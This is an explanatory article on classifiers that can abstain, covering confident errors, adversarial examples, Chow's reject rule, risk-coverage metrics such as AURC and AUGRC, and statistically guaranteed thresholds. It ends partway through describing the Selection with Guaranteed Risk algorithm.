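# Measuring confident errors and worst-case adversarial risk in classifiers that may abstain

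## What an abstaining classifier is and why confident errors matter

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "bird" or "bicycle", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers are now neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. A bird-or-bicycle classifier given a picture of a teapot still outputs "bird" or "bicycle".

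An abstaining classifier can return either a label or no answer. When it gives no answer, the decision is left to a person, a slower program or a second attempt with better data. Researchers also call it a selective classifier, or a classifier with a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes it as a predictor, which picks the label, combined with a rejector, which determines whether the label goes out. The rejector can be a separate filter in front of the predictor, or it can work from the predictor's output. A single network can also do both jobs, with "no answer" as one extra output.

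Many rejectors rely on a confidence score, a number that the system attaches to each answer. The system abstains when the score falls below a threshold chosen by the designer. In neural networks, a common score is the largest value in the final layer, where each label gets a positive number and the numbers sum to one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) pointed out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that the score only has to rank answers that are likely to be right above those that are likely to be wrong. It doesn't have to be an accurate probability, though people often read it as one. Suppose a network's scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.99, but it is wrong far more often than those scores suggest. If the wrong answers cluster at the bottom of the range, a threshold of 0.93 can still remove most of them.

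Ranking answers well is hard partly because a classifier can go wrong in two different situations. Hendrickx and colleagues call one ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model is too simple to capture the real pattern, and more training data may not help. The other is novelty, where the input is too unlike the training examples. A broken sensor or a person trying to mislead the system can produce such an input. A filter that only compares inputs with the training data may catch the broken sensor but still pass a borderline case that looks ordinary.

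### Right answer, wrong answer, abstention

When an input has a known correct label, an abstaining classifier can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest to find classifiers that could tell birds from bicycles without ever answering wrongly, even under attack. The paper defines a "confident mistake" as the model giving one label when every member of a panel of people gives the other. "Confident error" is another term for this kind of mistake, in which the classifier gives a wrong label when it could have abstained.

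A confident error is a wrong label that the system gives instead of abstaining, so the word "confident" is a little misleading. Brown and colleagues sometimes write of wrong labels assigned "with high confidence", but their definition sets no minimum score and lets designers use any mechanism for abstaining. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a bird "bicycle" with a score of 0.61. This is a confident error if the system abstains only below 0.60, but with a threshold of 0.70 the system would abstain. Confident errors therefore depend on the whole system, including its threshold, and can't be counted from the network's scores alone.

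### Why a wrong answer can cost more than no answer

Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant whose owner asks it to text a sensitive message to someone. If the assistant has a low confidence score for the recipient's name, it can ask for confirmation, which takes the owner a few seconds. If it has the wrong name and a high score, it sends the message to the wrong person, and the owner can't take it back.

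They cite a real incident alongside the example. In May 2018 Amazon confirmed that an Echo speaker had recorded a Portland, Oregon, couple's private conversation about hardwood floors and sent it to an acquaintance, as Hessler (2018) reported in *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation*. Amazon's explanation, which appears in WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*, complicates the lesson because the speaker did ask for confirmation. It mistook a background word for "Alexa" and later talk for a request to send a message. It then asked aloud "To whom?" and matched more background talk to a name in the contact list. When it asked whether that name was right, it interpreted further background talk as a yes. The confirmation step failed because the same faulty speech recognition handled the reply, which shows that the value of an abstention depends on what happens after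 it.

When a sound fallback exists, a confident error can do far more harm than an abstention. The vision system of a self-driving car might report an empty road when a person is standing in it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on abstaining systems, describes a car in dense fog that slows down or stops when its visual input is too uncertain, and a diagnostic program that passes an unclear tumour to a radiologist. Both fallbacks take some time, but a confident error in either case could lead to a death.

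Abstaining also has drawbacks, and they can be hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of deciding how much worse an error is than disengaging an autopilot, which hands control to a human driver who may be asleep. Abstention can also be abused. Rabanser showed that an operator can train a model to report low confidence for chosen groups of people, and so covertly deny them service while overall accuracy stays high. Whether an error is worse than an abstention depends on the use. It is worse for the text message and the car in fog, but the designer of any other system has to justify that judgement for that system.

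Setting a very high confidence threshold helps reduce errors on ordinary inputs, but it is not enough in general. As Brown and colleagues note, these systems often report high confidence on blatant errors, and an attacker can search for those.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the best-known errors of this kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimization to search for a tiny change to the pixels that would make the network output a different label they had chosen. The search succeeded for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. One set of altered photographs looks just like the originals to a person, but the network labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from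 0 to 1.

In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, but tailored to the network, reduced its accuracy to zero, so general fragility does not explain the errors. The tailored images also fooled other networks fairly often, including some trained on entirely different examples, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

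Szegedy and colleagues called these altered images adversarial examples, and many researchers still use the term in that sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda. A small, well-crafted change makes the network give the picture a different, incorrect label, though it looks the same to a person. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an existing image. A photograph of a real bird, taken from an angle that the attacker expects to confuse the network, would qualify.

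Most work on defences has used the narrow sense, together with a perturbation limit. The tester gives the attacker an image with a known label, and the attacker may alter it only up to a fixed limit under a stated distance measure. One common rule is that no pixel may change by more than 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Brown and Olsson (2018) explain in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that this limit is practical because researchers can assume the original label still applies after a small enough change. A computer can therefore score thousands of attacks without anyone looking at the altered images.

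The limit is much weaker as a description of what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need changes that people cannot notice, and found no compelling case. Subtlety can help, since it may delay detection or make the attack easier to deny, but attackers who fail with subtle changes can make bigger ones. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. To get past software that recognises the footage, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

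The usual distance measures also match human perception poorly. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images these measures count it as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons outside security to study small changes. But a defence designed for changes within the limit may not protect against any beyond it. Brown and colleagues observe that a classifier that withstands small changes to every pixel can still fail when an attacker rotates the image slightly.

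Their 2018 proposal therefore dropped the perturbation limit. An attacker could submit any image, such as a new photograph, a 3D rendering or a composite from image-editing software, provided that everyone on a panel of people agreed that it showed a bird, or that it showed a bicycle. Because there was no longer a labeled original to supply the label, people had to inspect every submission. To compensate for the attacker's greater freedom, the proposal let the classifier abstain on every attacking image without penalty.

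### From character recognition to selective classification

The idea of letting a classifier abstain is much older than adversarial examples. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, which worn print and electrical noise can corrupt. Chow treated reading as a decision problem and weighted the consequences of each possible decision. The optimum design had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for those it should not try to name. Chow also proposed an alternative goal of minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate.

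Five years later, Highleyman (1962) set the loss for a rejection between those for a correct answer and an error. This ordering gives the machine a reason to reject some characters and read others. If the loss were greater for rejecting a character than for misreading it, the machine should always guess, and if it were smaller than for reading the character correctly, the machine should never answer.

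Engineers soon reported results in the same terms. Casey and Nagy (1966), working on Chinese characters, gave an error rate of 1 percent with 7 percent rejects on new data. NIST, the US standards institute, later scored more than 40 character-reading systems at a conference on census forms. Most entrants supplied confidence scores with their answers, and most of the others sent files marking which characters to score as rejects.

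Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out that this early theory was restricted to the case where the underlying probabilities are fully known, which they aren't for a system that learns from examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for the field and studied what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017.

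The 2018 proposal added an attacker. Worn print damages characters regardless of which ones the machine will misread, so an average over many characters fairly measures the machine's performance. An attacker, however, searches for the inputs it gets wrong and may need only one.

### Errors mean little without coverage

A classifier that abstains on every input never makes a confident error, even under attack, but it is useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener note this trivial way to reach zero error, and the contest proposal rules it out by requiring a minimum score on ordinary pictures. An error count should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually increases the number of errors.

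The conflict remains even after the designer rules out the extreme case. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, some data distributions force any learner that guarantees zero error to reject everything. This happens even though a perfect boundary exists, because the learner cannot be certain from a finite sample where that boundary lies.

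Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two language models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly, got 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. The older model was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. Error rate alone can also mislead, because a model that declined every question would make no errors.

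## Measuring accuracy, coverage and confident errors on ordinary data

To measure an abstaining classifier on ordinary data, a tester runs it on labelled inputs that were not used in its training and counts the correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Hendrickx and colleagues assume that the test set represents the conditions of use, so it must also contain the kinds of input the classifier should reject. If users will send blurred photographs, for example, some of the test photographs should be blurred.

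Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, each showing a bird or a bicycle. With no threshold, a classifier answers on all of them and gets 30 wrong. With a lenient threshold, it answers on 900 and gets 9 wrong. With a strict threshold, it answers on 800 and gets 4 wrong.

Let N be the number of test inputs, A the number the classifier answers, and E the number of confident errors. Then:

- coverage = A / N
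- selective risk = E / A
- generalized risk = E / N = selective risk × coverage

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 796 | 4 | 200 | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Lenient | 891 | 9 | 100 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| None | 970 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Selective risk is useful to someone who has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. Under the lenient threshold, 1 answer in 100 is wrong. For someone who runs many images through the system and wants to know how many wrong labels will come out, the useful measure is generalized risk, which here is 9 wrong labels for every 1,000 images submitted. The term generalized risk comes from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which calls such an error a silent failure.

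Selective risk and generalized risk can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. A classifier that answers 500 of the 1,000 images and gets 3 wrong has a selective risk of 0.6 percent, worse than the strict setting's 0.5 percent. Its generalized risk is 0.3 percent, better than the strict setting's 0.4 percent, because it answers so few images that it gives fewer wrong labels in total. Neither ratio penalizes abstention, so both should be reported with coverage. Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

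A single score that rewards well-placed abstentions can still favour never abstaining. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one that counts a decision as good if the classifier answers correctly or abstains on an input it would have got wrong. The strict threshold gives 796 correct answers and stops 26 of the 30 errors, so it earns 822 good decisions. The lenient threshold earns 912, and having no threshold earns 970. An unnecessary abstention lowers this score exactly as much as a confident error, and few people who build an abstaining classifier would consider the two equally bad.

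### Chow's rule

Choosing between the thresholds takes a price for each outcome. Let a confident error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention c. The strict threshold then costs 4 + 200c in total, and the lenient one costs 9 + 100c. The strict threshold is cheaper when

4 + 200c < 9 + 100c, which means c < 0.05.

Raising the threshold from lenient to strict adds 100 abstentions and removes 5 errors, or 20 abstentions for each error removed, so the strict threshold is cheaper when an abstention costs less than 5 percent of an error. If an error costs $100 and a person charges $3 to label a rejected image, the total is $1,000 with the strict threshold and $1,200 with the lenient one. If the person charges $10, the totals are $2,400 and $1,900, and the lenient threshold is cheaper. Using no threshold is cheapest only when an abstention costs more than 21 percent of an error, because the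 classifier would mislabel 21 of the 100 images that the lenient threshold rejects.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) turns the same reasoning into a general rule for individual inputs. Let p be the probability that the classifier's best label for an input is right. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, and abstaining has a fixed loss of c. The classifier should therefore answer when p > 1 − c and abstain when p < 1 − c, and either choice is equally good when p = 1 − c. If the probabilities are correct, this rule minimizes the expected loss on each input and therefore the expected total. With c = 0.05, the classifier should answer only when its best label has more than a 95 percent chance of being right.

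*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case where the penalty is c = 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for an error. If the classes are "bird" and "bicycle", the classifier outputs "bird" when the probability of a bird is above 0.8, outputs "bicycle" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. The more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, so there is no reason to abstain when the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error.

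The 5 percent figure for the two thresholds is an average over the 100 images between them. The classifier may be nearly certain to label some of those images correctly and have close to an even chance on others. A threshold between the strict and lenient ones could then give a lower total loss than either.

Chow's rule also depends on accurate class probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Designers who can't trust the scores as probabilities can still count errors on labelled data at several thresholds, as in the 1,000-image example, and choose the one with the lowest loss.

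Sometimes nobody can choose a value for c, because that requires comparing an error with an abstention, such as a missed tumour with half an hour of a radiologist's time. The designer can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these two approaches and Chow's lead to the same kind of solution. The classifier ranks inputs by expected loss and answers those below a cut-off, if necessary deciding at random whether to answer inputs exactly on it. An engineer can therefore work on the ranking first and leave the cut-off to someone who knows the application.

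A single price per error is itself a simplification. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave every question in a test of language models its own error cost L. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and declining an answerable question loses a fixed amount R. The best policy is then to answer when

p ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L).

The researchers mainly used R = 2, at which answering a question with L = 5 requires 50 percent confidence and answering one with L = 50 requires 94 percent. The values of L are relative judgements. Language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would matter most and least, and the researchers checked a sample against human opinion. But for any classifier, if coverage, selective risk and generalized risk simply count errors, they are the same whether the 4 errors are trivial or fatal.

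### Building the risk-coverage curve

Two thresholds give two points. The risk-coverage curve gives the result for every threshold at once, and a tester can build it from a single run:

1. Run the classifier on the whole test set with abstention switched off, and record each label and its confidence score.
2. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list. After the first k answers, coverage is k/N, and selective risk is the number of errors so far divided by k.
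4. Plot selective risk against coverage.

For the 1,000 images, the curve shows an error rate of 0.5 percent at 80 percent coverage, 1 percent at 90 percent coverage and 3 percent at full coverage. The value at full coverage is always the overall error rate, because it includes every answer regardless of the order of the list.

Suppose classifier X labels ten images, and only its fifth and sixth most confident answers are wrong. Its selective risk is zero for the first four answers, 1/5 (20 percent) for the first five and 2/6 (33 percent) for the first six. It then falls to 29, 25, 22 and finally 20 percent as the remaining correct answers are included. So a stricter threshold doesn't always reduce selective risk. Going from ten answers to six would raise it from 20 to 33 percent.

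Two reference curves help in reading a real one. If the scores are random, the curve is, on average, flat at the overall error rate. If every correct answer outranks every wrong one, the curve stays at zero until the correct answers run out and then climbs. Changing the scores can't improve on this second curve, because it only reorders the answers. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this limit as a first check on whether a target is feasible. The share of given answers that are correct cannot exceed overall accuracy divided by coverage.

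They applied the check to rare disease diagnosis. Eight small language models named the right disease first in at most 4.6 percent of ultra-rare cases. If one of these models answered only 10 percent of cases, at most 46 percent of its answers could be right, so no confidence score could reach a target of 50 percent. Exomiser, a program that ranks genes by how well they match a patient's symptoms, was right in 13.3 percent of ultra-rare cases. Its ceiling at 10 percent coverage was therefore 100 percent, but its best accuracy at that coverage was 29.0 percent, using the gap between its top two scores as the confidence score. A better confidence score could therefore help Exomiser reach the target, but the language models would first have to diagnose more cases correctly.

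Rabanser measures the distance between a classifier's curve and the perfect one, and explains why calibration alone cannot fix errors in the ranking. Calibration adjusts scores so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90 percent of the time. If the adjustment keeps the answers in the same order, the curve does not change. Calibration may still be worth doing, because Chow's rule needs real probabilities.

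The left-hand end of the curve is unreliable. The first point is either 0 or 100 percent because it depends on a single image, and the next few points are nearly as unstable. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that part of the curve may be missing as coverage approaches zero.

### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many classifiers usually want one number, and the common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. On a finite test set it is the average of the selective risks at all N steps:

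AURC = (1/N) × (E₁/1 + E₂/2 + … + E_N/N),

where E_k is the number of errors among the k most confident answers. Lower is better. For classifier X the ten selective risks average 0.149. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes AURC as a popular summary.

AURC depends on both how often the classifier is right and how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right half the time and ranks its answers perfectly has an AURC of about 0.15. One that is right 90 percent of the time but has random scores has a better AURC, about 0.10.

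Researchers measure ranking on its own with AUROC_f, the "failure" version of a standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC_f is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5 on average. Classifier X has 8 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, which make 16 pairs. Four correct answers rank above both errors and four rank below both, so 8 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and AUROC_f is 0.5.

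Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives far too much weight to errors near the top of the list. The table compares X with two other classifiers on ten images. Classifier Y is wrong on its most confident answer and its least confident one. Classifier Z is wrong on its fourth, fifth and sixth answers, so it makes X's errors and one more. The last column gives AUGRC, the measure Traub and colleagues propose instead.

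| Classifier | Wrong answers, by rank | Accuracy | AUROC_f | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| Y | 1, 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| Z | 4, 5, 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

X and Y have the same accuracy and the same AUROC_f, but Y's AURC is twice as high. Z makes more errors than Y and ranks its answers less well, yet it has a lower, and therefore better, AURC. Traub and colleagues demonstrate the same reversal with 20 predictions. They argue that a summary measure should at least improve when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same.

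The cause is the division by k. An error on the first answer adds 1 to selective risk at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. An error on the last answer adds only 1/N at the final step. In a test of 1,000 images, an error on the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the list.

### AUGRC, the alternative

Traub and colleagues keep the list and the horizontal axis but plot generalized risk instead. Each error raises the curve by 1/N from the point where it appears, whatever its rank, so the curve never falls. The area under this curve is AUGRC. An error on the most confident of 1,000 answers adds about twice as much to the area as one halfway down the list, because it counts over about twice as much of the curve.

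AUGRC has a simple meaning as a probability. Draw two test inputs at random and use the second one's confidence score as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the first input is a confident error at that threshold. Write acc for the accuracy with no abstentions. There are two ways for this to happen:

- Both inputs are errors, which has probability (1 − acc)². The first has the higher score half the time, and this gives ½(1 − acc)².
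- The first is an error and the second is correct, which has probability (1 − acc)·acc. The error has the higher score with probability 1 − AUROC_f.

Adding the two gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

(Their own explanation in words describes an event for two inputs in either order, which is twice as likely as the formula's value.)

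Suppose accuracy and AUROC_f are both 0.9. The first term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the second is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005, so AUGRC is 0.014. This means that 1.4 percent of inputs are confident errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. The same classifier would have an AUGRC of 0.05 with random scores and 0.005 with perfect ranking. The worst possible value is 0.5.

The formula also helps in deciding what to improve. In this example, raising AUROC_f from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers AUGRC to 0.0095, while raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.95 instead lowers it to 0.006, because fewer errors shrink both terms. When two classifiers have equal accuracy, AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC_f, so it adds no information about which is better.

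Other repairs to AURC have been less successful. One subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy, to isolate the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues cite several studies in which the result still depended on accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, compares AURC with the value for random rejection. That makes the number easier to interpret, but an error among the most confident predictions still has the same outsized weight.

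### How much the choice matters

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set. The order was stable under each measure, so the differences came from the choice of measure.

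A change in the order of methods doesn't show which order is right, but one of their comparisons comes close to showing it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared a network trained with an extra output for abstaining with one run many times with random parts switched off to measure how uncertain the combined prediction is. The first method was more accurate and ranked its own predictions better, yet the second had the better AURC. Among the 13 scores, AURC placed the first method eighth and the second fifth, while AUGRC placed the first third and the second seventh.

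The first method made 446 errors, and four of them, among its most confident 27 percent of answers, accounted for much of the harm to its AURC. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind both methods' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore penalize a classifier most heavily for mistakes in the test set. Whichever measure a tester uses, it's worth looking at the ten or twenty most confident errors before reporting anything.

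Two groups have shown that AURC has a coherent meaning. Franc and colleagues show that it estimates the selective risk a user can expect if the target coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that it is a weighted average error in which errors made with higher confidence count for more. If G is the share of inputs with an equal or lower confidence score, an error has weight −ln(1 − G). That is 0.69 at the median confidence score, 2.3 at the threshold for the most confident tenth of inputs and 4.6 at the threshold for the most confident hundredth. The weights average 1 over all inputs, so AURC is the overall error rate reweighted by confidence rank. They also show that the usual formula approaches the true value as the test set grows, though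 it is somewhat biased on small test sets.

This work justifies AURC as a statistic and makes it usable as a training objective, but it doesn't remove the objection. AURC's weight, −ln(1 − G), grows without limit towards the top of the list, whereas AUGRC's weight, G, never exceeds 1. Three of the same researchers later conceded much of the point in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), where they write that AURC gives "extremely large weights" to high-confidence examples, although the order among those examples usually means little. Their new training objective concentrates on the low-confidence region instead.

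The heavy weights make sense for a system that may run at 1 or 2 percent coverage, where one error near the top raises the error rate at nearly every available setting, but few systems run at such low coverage. At 80 percent coverage, an error with a score of 0.999 and one with a score just above the threshold both reach the user and do the same harm. AUGRC is the better choice for comparing methods in general, mainly because it can't get worse when the classifier gets better.

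### Small choices that change the numbers

Published areas with the same name are not always comparable. Many answers can share one score, especially when a network often outputs 1.00, and the order within such a group is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, averages over all orders within the group so that the result doesn't depend on how the file lists the images.

The AUGRC value also depends on how the area is calculated. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which matches the formula above. Using the height at the end of each step instead increases the area by the error rate divided by 2N, so classifier X would score 0.11 instead of 0.10. The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but Kuboyama notes that it can still reverse a close comparison.

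*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and tested on five different splits of the data and adjusted the confidence scores separately for each. A score of 0.9 may therefore not mean the same thing in every split, so pooling all the test answers into one list can give quite a different AURC from averaging the five values.

Comparing abstaining classifiers by AUGRC also takes more labelled data than comparing them by accuracy. If two classifiers give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, so its label can't affect which is more accurate. The label can still affect which has the lower AUGRC, because one classifier may rank the error high in confidence and the other may rank it low. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labels for the images on which the classifiers disagreed were always enough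 to identify the most accurate classifier, but never enough to identify the one with the lowest AUGRC. Even when the labels to reveal were chosen with hindsight, the AUGRC comparison required 56 to 57 percent of the labels on average.

### What to report

The area under a risk-coverage curve averages over many settings that nobody will use, so a report also needs at least one operating point, meaning a threshold together with the coverage and selective risk it produces. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains that a method can have the better area because it does better at 50 to 70 percent coverage, yet be the wrong choice for a system that runs at 80 percent, where it does worse. Traub and colleagues also consider the operating point the right basis for judging a particular application, and they suggest limiting the area to part of the curve when some levels of coverage are irrelevant.

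Many papers report selective risk at round levels of coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses 80 and 90 percent, and *ShiftGuard* uses 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent. These figures make methods easy to compare, but the tester finds the threshold for each level by sorting the answers on the test set. A deployed system needs a threshold fixed in advance, and one that gave 80 percent coverage on one batch of images may give 74 percent on the next. For a deployed system, the report should therefore state the threshold, how the designer chose it and the coverage it produced on new data.

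A report should show the full risk-coverage curve beside the operating point, because readers may weigh abstentions and errors differently. A hospital that considers an abstention 2 percent as bad as an error would choose a different point on the curve from a photo archive that considers it 30 percent as bad. If the report also gives an area, it should name the measure, say how it was calculated, and list accuracy and AUROC_f separately so that readers can see whether the answers or the confidence scores need work.

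Raw counts matter most when errors are rare. From "796 correct, 4 wrong, 200 unanswered", a reader can work out every ratio in this section and apply any penalty for abstaining. A selective risk of 0.5 percent could come from 1 error in 200 answers or 400 in 80,000, and the confidence interval would be far wider for the first. Counts for each class are also useful. If all 4 errors were birds labelled "bicycle" and 150 of the 200 abstentions were also birds, the classifier would have a problem with birds that the overall figures would not show.

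## Setting the abstention threshold and bounding the error rate from a finite test

A designer may start with a requirement, such as "no more than 2 percent of answers may be wrong", and need a threshold that meets it on future inputs. The usual method is to choose the threshold using calibration data, which are labelled inputs not used in training. These data give only an estimate of the true selective risk, so the designer also sets δ, the acceptable chance that the true risk exceeds the target. With δ = 0.05, the procedure may choose a threshold that exceeds the target risk for at most 5 percent of calibration sets drawn from the same source.

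### Why the same data can't both choose the threshold and measure the error

Choosing the lowest threshold whose observed selective risk is within the target favours thresholds that happened to do well on the calibration data. Suppose the target is 1 percent, and at one threshold the classifier answers 800 calibration images with a true selective risk of 1.5 percent. It will make about 12 errors on average, but about 15 percent of the time it will make 8 or fewer and appear to meet the target. A designer who checks twenty thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is much more likely to choose one that passed by chance. The error rate measured on those same images will then be too low on average.

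*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold and still get a valid bound on the error rate. The designer can fix a list of thresholds in advance and compute a stricter bound that covers all of them, or choose the threshold on one set of data and compute the bound on another. The second method doesn't need a stricter bound, but it leaves fewer labels for each step. The first method gives a valid bound, but the raw error rate on the calibration data is still biased. An unbiased error rate requires fresh data, which *When should we trust the annotation?* gets by splitting the labelled data in half, setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other.

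### A threshold with a guarantee

For a single threshold fixed in advance, the standard bound is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit. If the classifier answers n calibration inputs and gets k wrong, the limit is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. For 4 errors in 800 answers and δ = 0.05, b is 1.14 percent, more than twice the observed 0.5 percent.

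Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, extended this to a choice among many thresholds by treating each one as a separate statistical test. The simplest version uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. If each of 20 bounds has at most a 0.25 percent chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5 percent. The designer may then pick any threshold that passes, even by looking at the same data again. The full procedure is:

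1. Fix the classifier, the confidence score, the target, δ and the list of thresholds before looking at any calibration label.
2. Count the answers and errors at each threshold on the calibration data.
3. Compute each upper limit, using δ divided by the number of thresholds.
4. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the target, choose the one that answers most inputs. If there are none, report that no threshold qualifies.
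5. Run the chosen threshold once on fresh data, and report its coverage and selective risk.

The table applies this to the 1,000 bird and bicycle images, now used as calibration data, with δ = 0.05.

| Threshold | Errors / answers | Limit if it is the only threshold | Limit if one of 3 | Limit if one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 / 800 | 1.14% | 1.35% | 1.68% |
| Lenient | 9 / 900 | 1.74% | 1.97% | 2.34% |
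| None | 30 / 1,000 | 4.05% | 4.37% | 4.85% |

If the target is 2 percent and the list has three thresholds, the lenient one just qualifies. If the list had twenty, only the strict one of these three would qualify, so the longer list could reduce coverage by up to 10 percentage points.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The designer tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strict to loose, using the full δ each time and stopping at the first failure. Here the strict threshold passes at 1.14 percent, the lenient one passes at 1.74 percent and the third fails, so the lenient threshold qualifies regardless of how many others were left to test. If the first threshold is very strict, the classifier may answer too few inputs to pass, even if it makes no errors. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) therefore starts at a threshold where the classifier should answer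 enough inputs. In tests on language models solving mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems each and a target of three-quarters of the model's usual error rate, this raised average coverage from 5 percent to 16 percent.

These bounds are cautious. *ShiftGuard* applied the Bonferroni version to 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size on CIFAR-10, where the classifier got 7.1 percent of the test images wrong without abstaining. With a target error rate of 5 percent, 1,000 calibration images and the best score, the classifier answered 85 percent of the test images and got only 2.05 percent of those wrong, so a less cautious rule could have let it answer more. With 250 calibration images, no threshold could qualify for two of the five scores.

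Balaji also points out that a valid procedure can produce untrustworthy results. A procedure can't violate its guarantee when it approves no threshold, so frequent refusals can hide a high failure rate among the thresholds it does approve. In one simulation it approved a threshold for only 0.4 percent of calibration sets, and 69 percent of those thresholds exceeded the target. Its failure rate across all calibration sets was still less than 0.3 percent, well within the permitted 10 percent. Most of the excesses were small, typically 4 to 12 percent of the target. But if the chance of approving any threshold is below δ, the guarantee alone doesn't protect someone who uses an approved one. A designer can estimate that chance by simulation before paying for labels.

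### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The 2017 algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, searches for a threshold instead of testing a fixed list:

1. Sort the m calibration inputs by confidence score.
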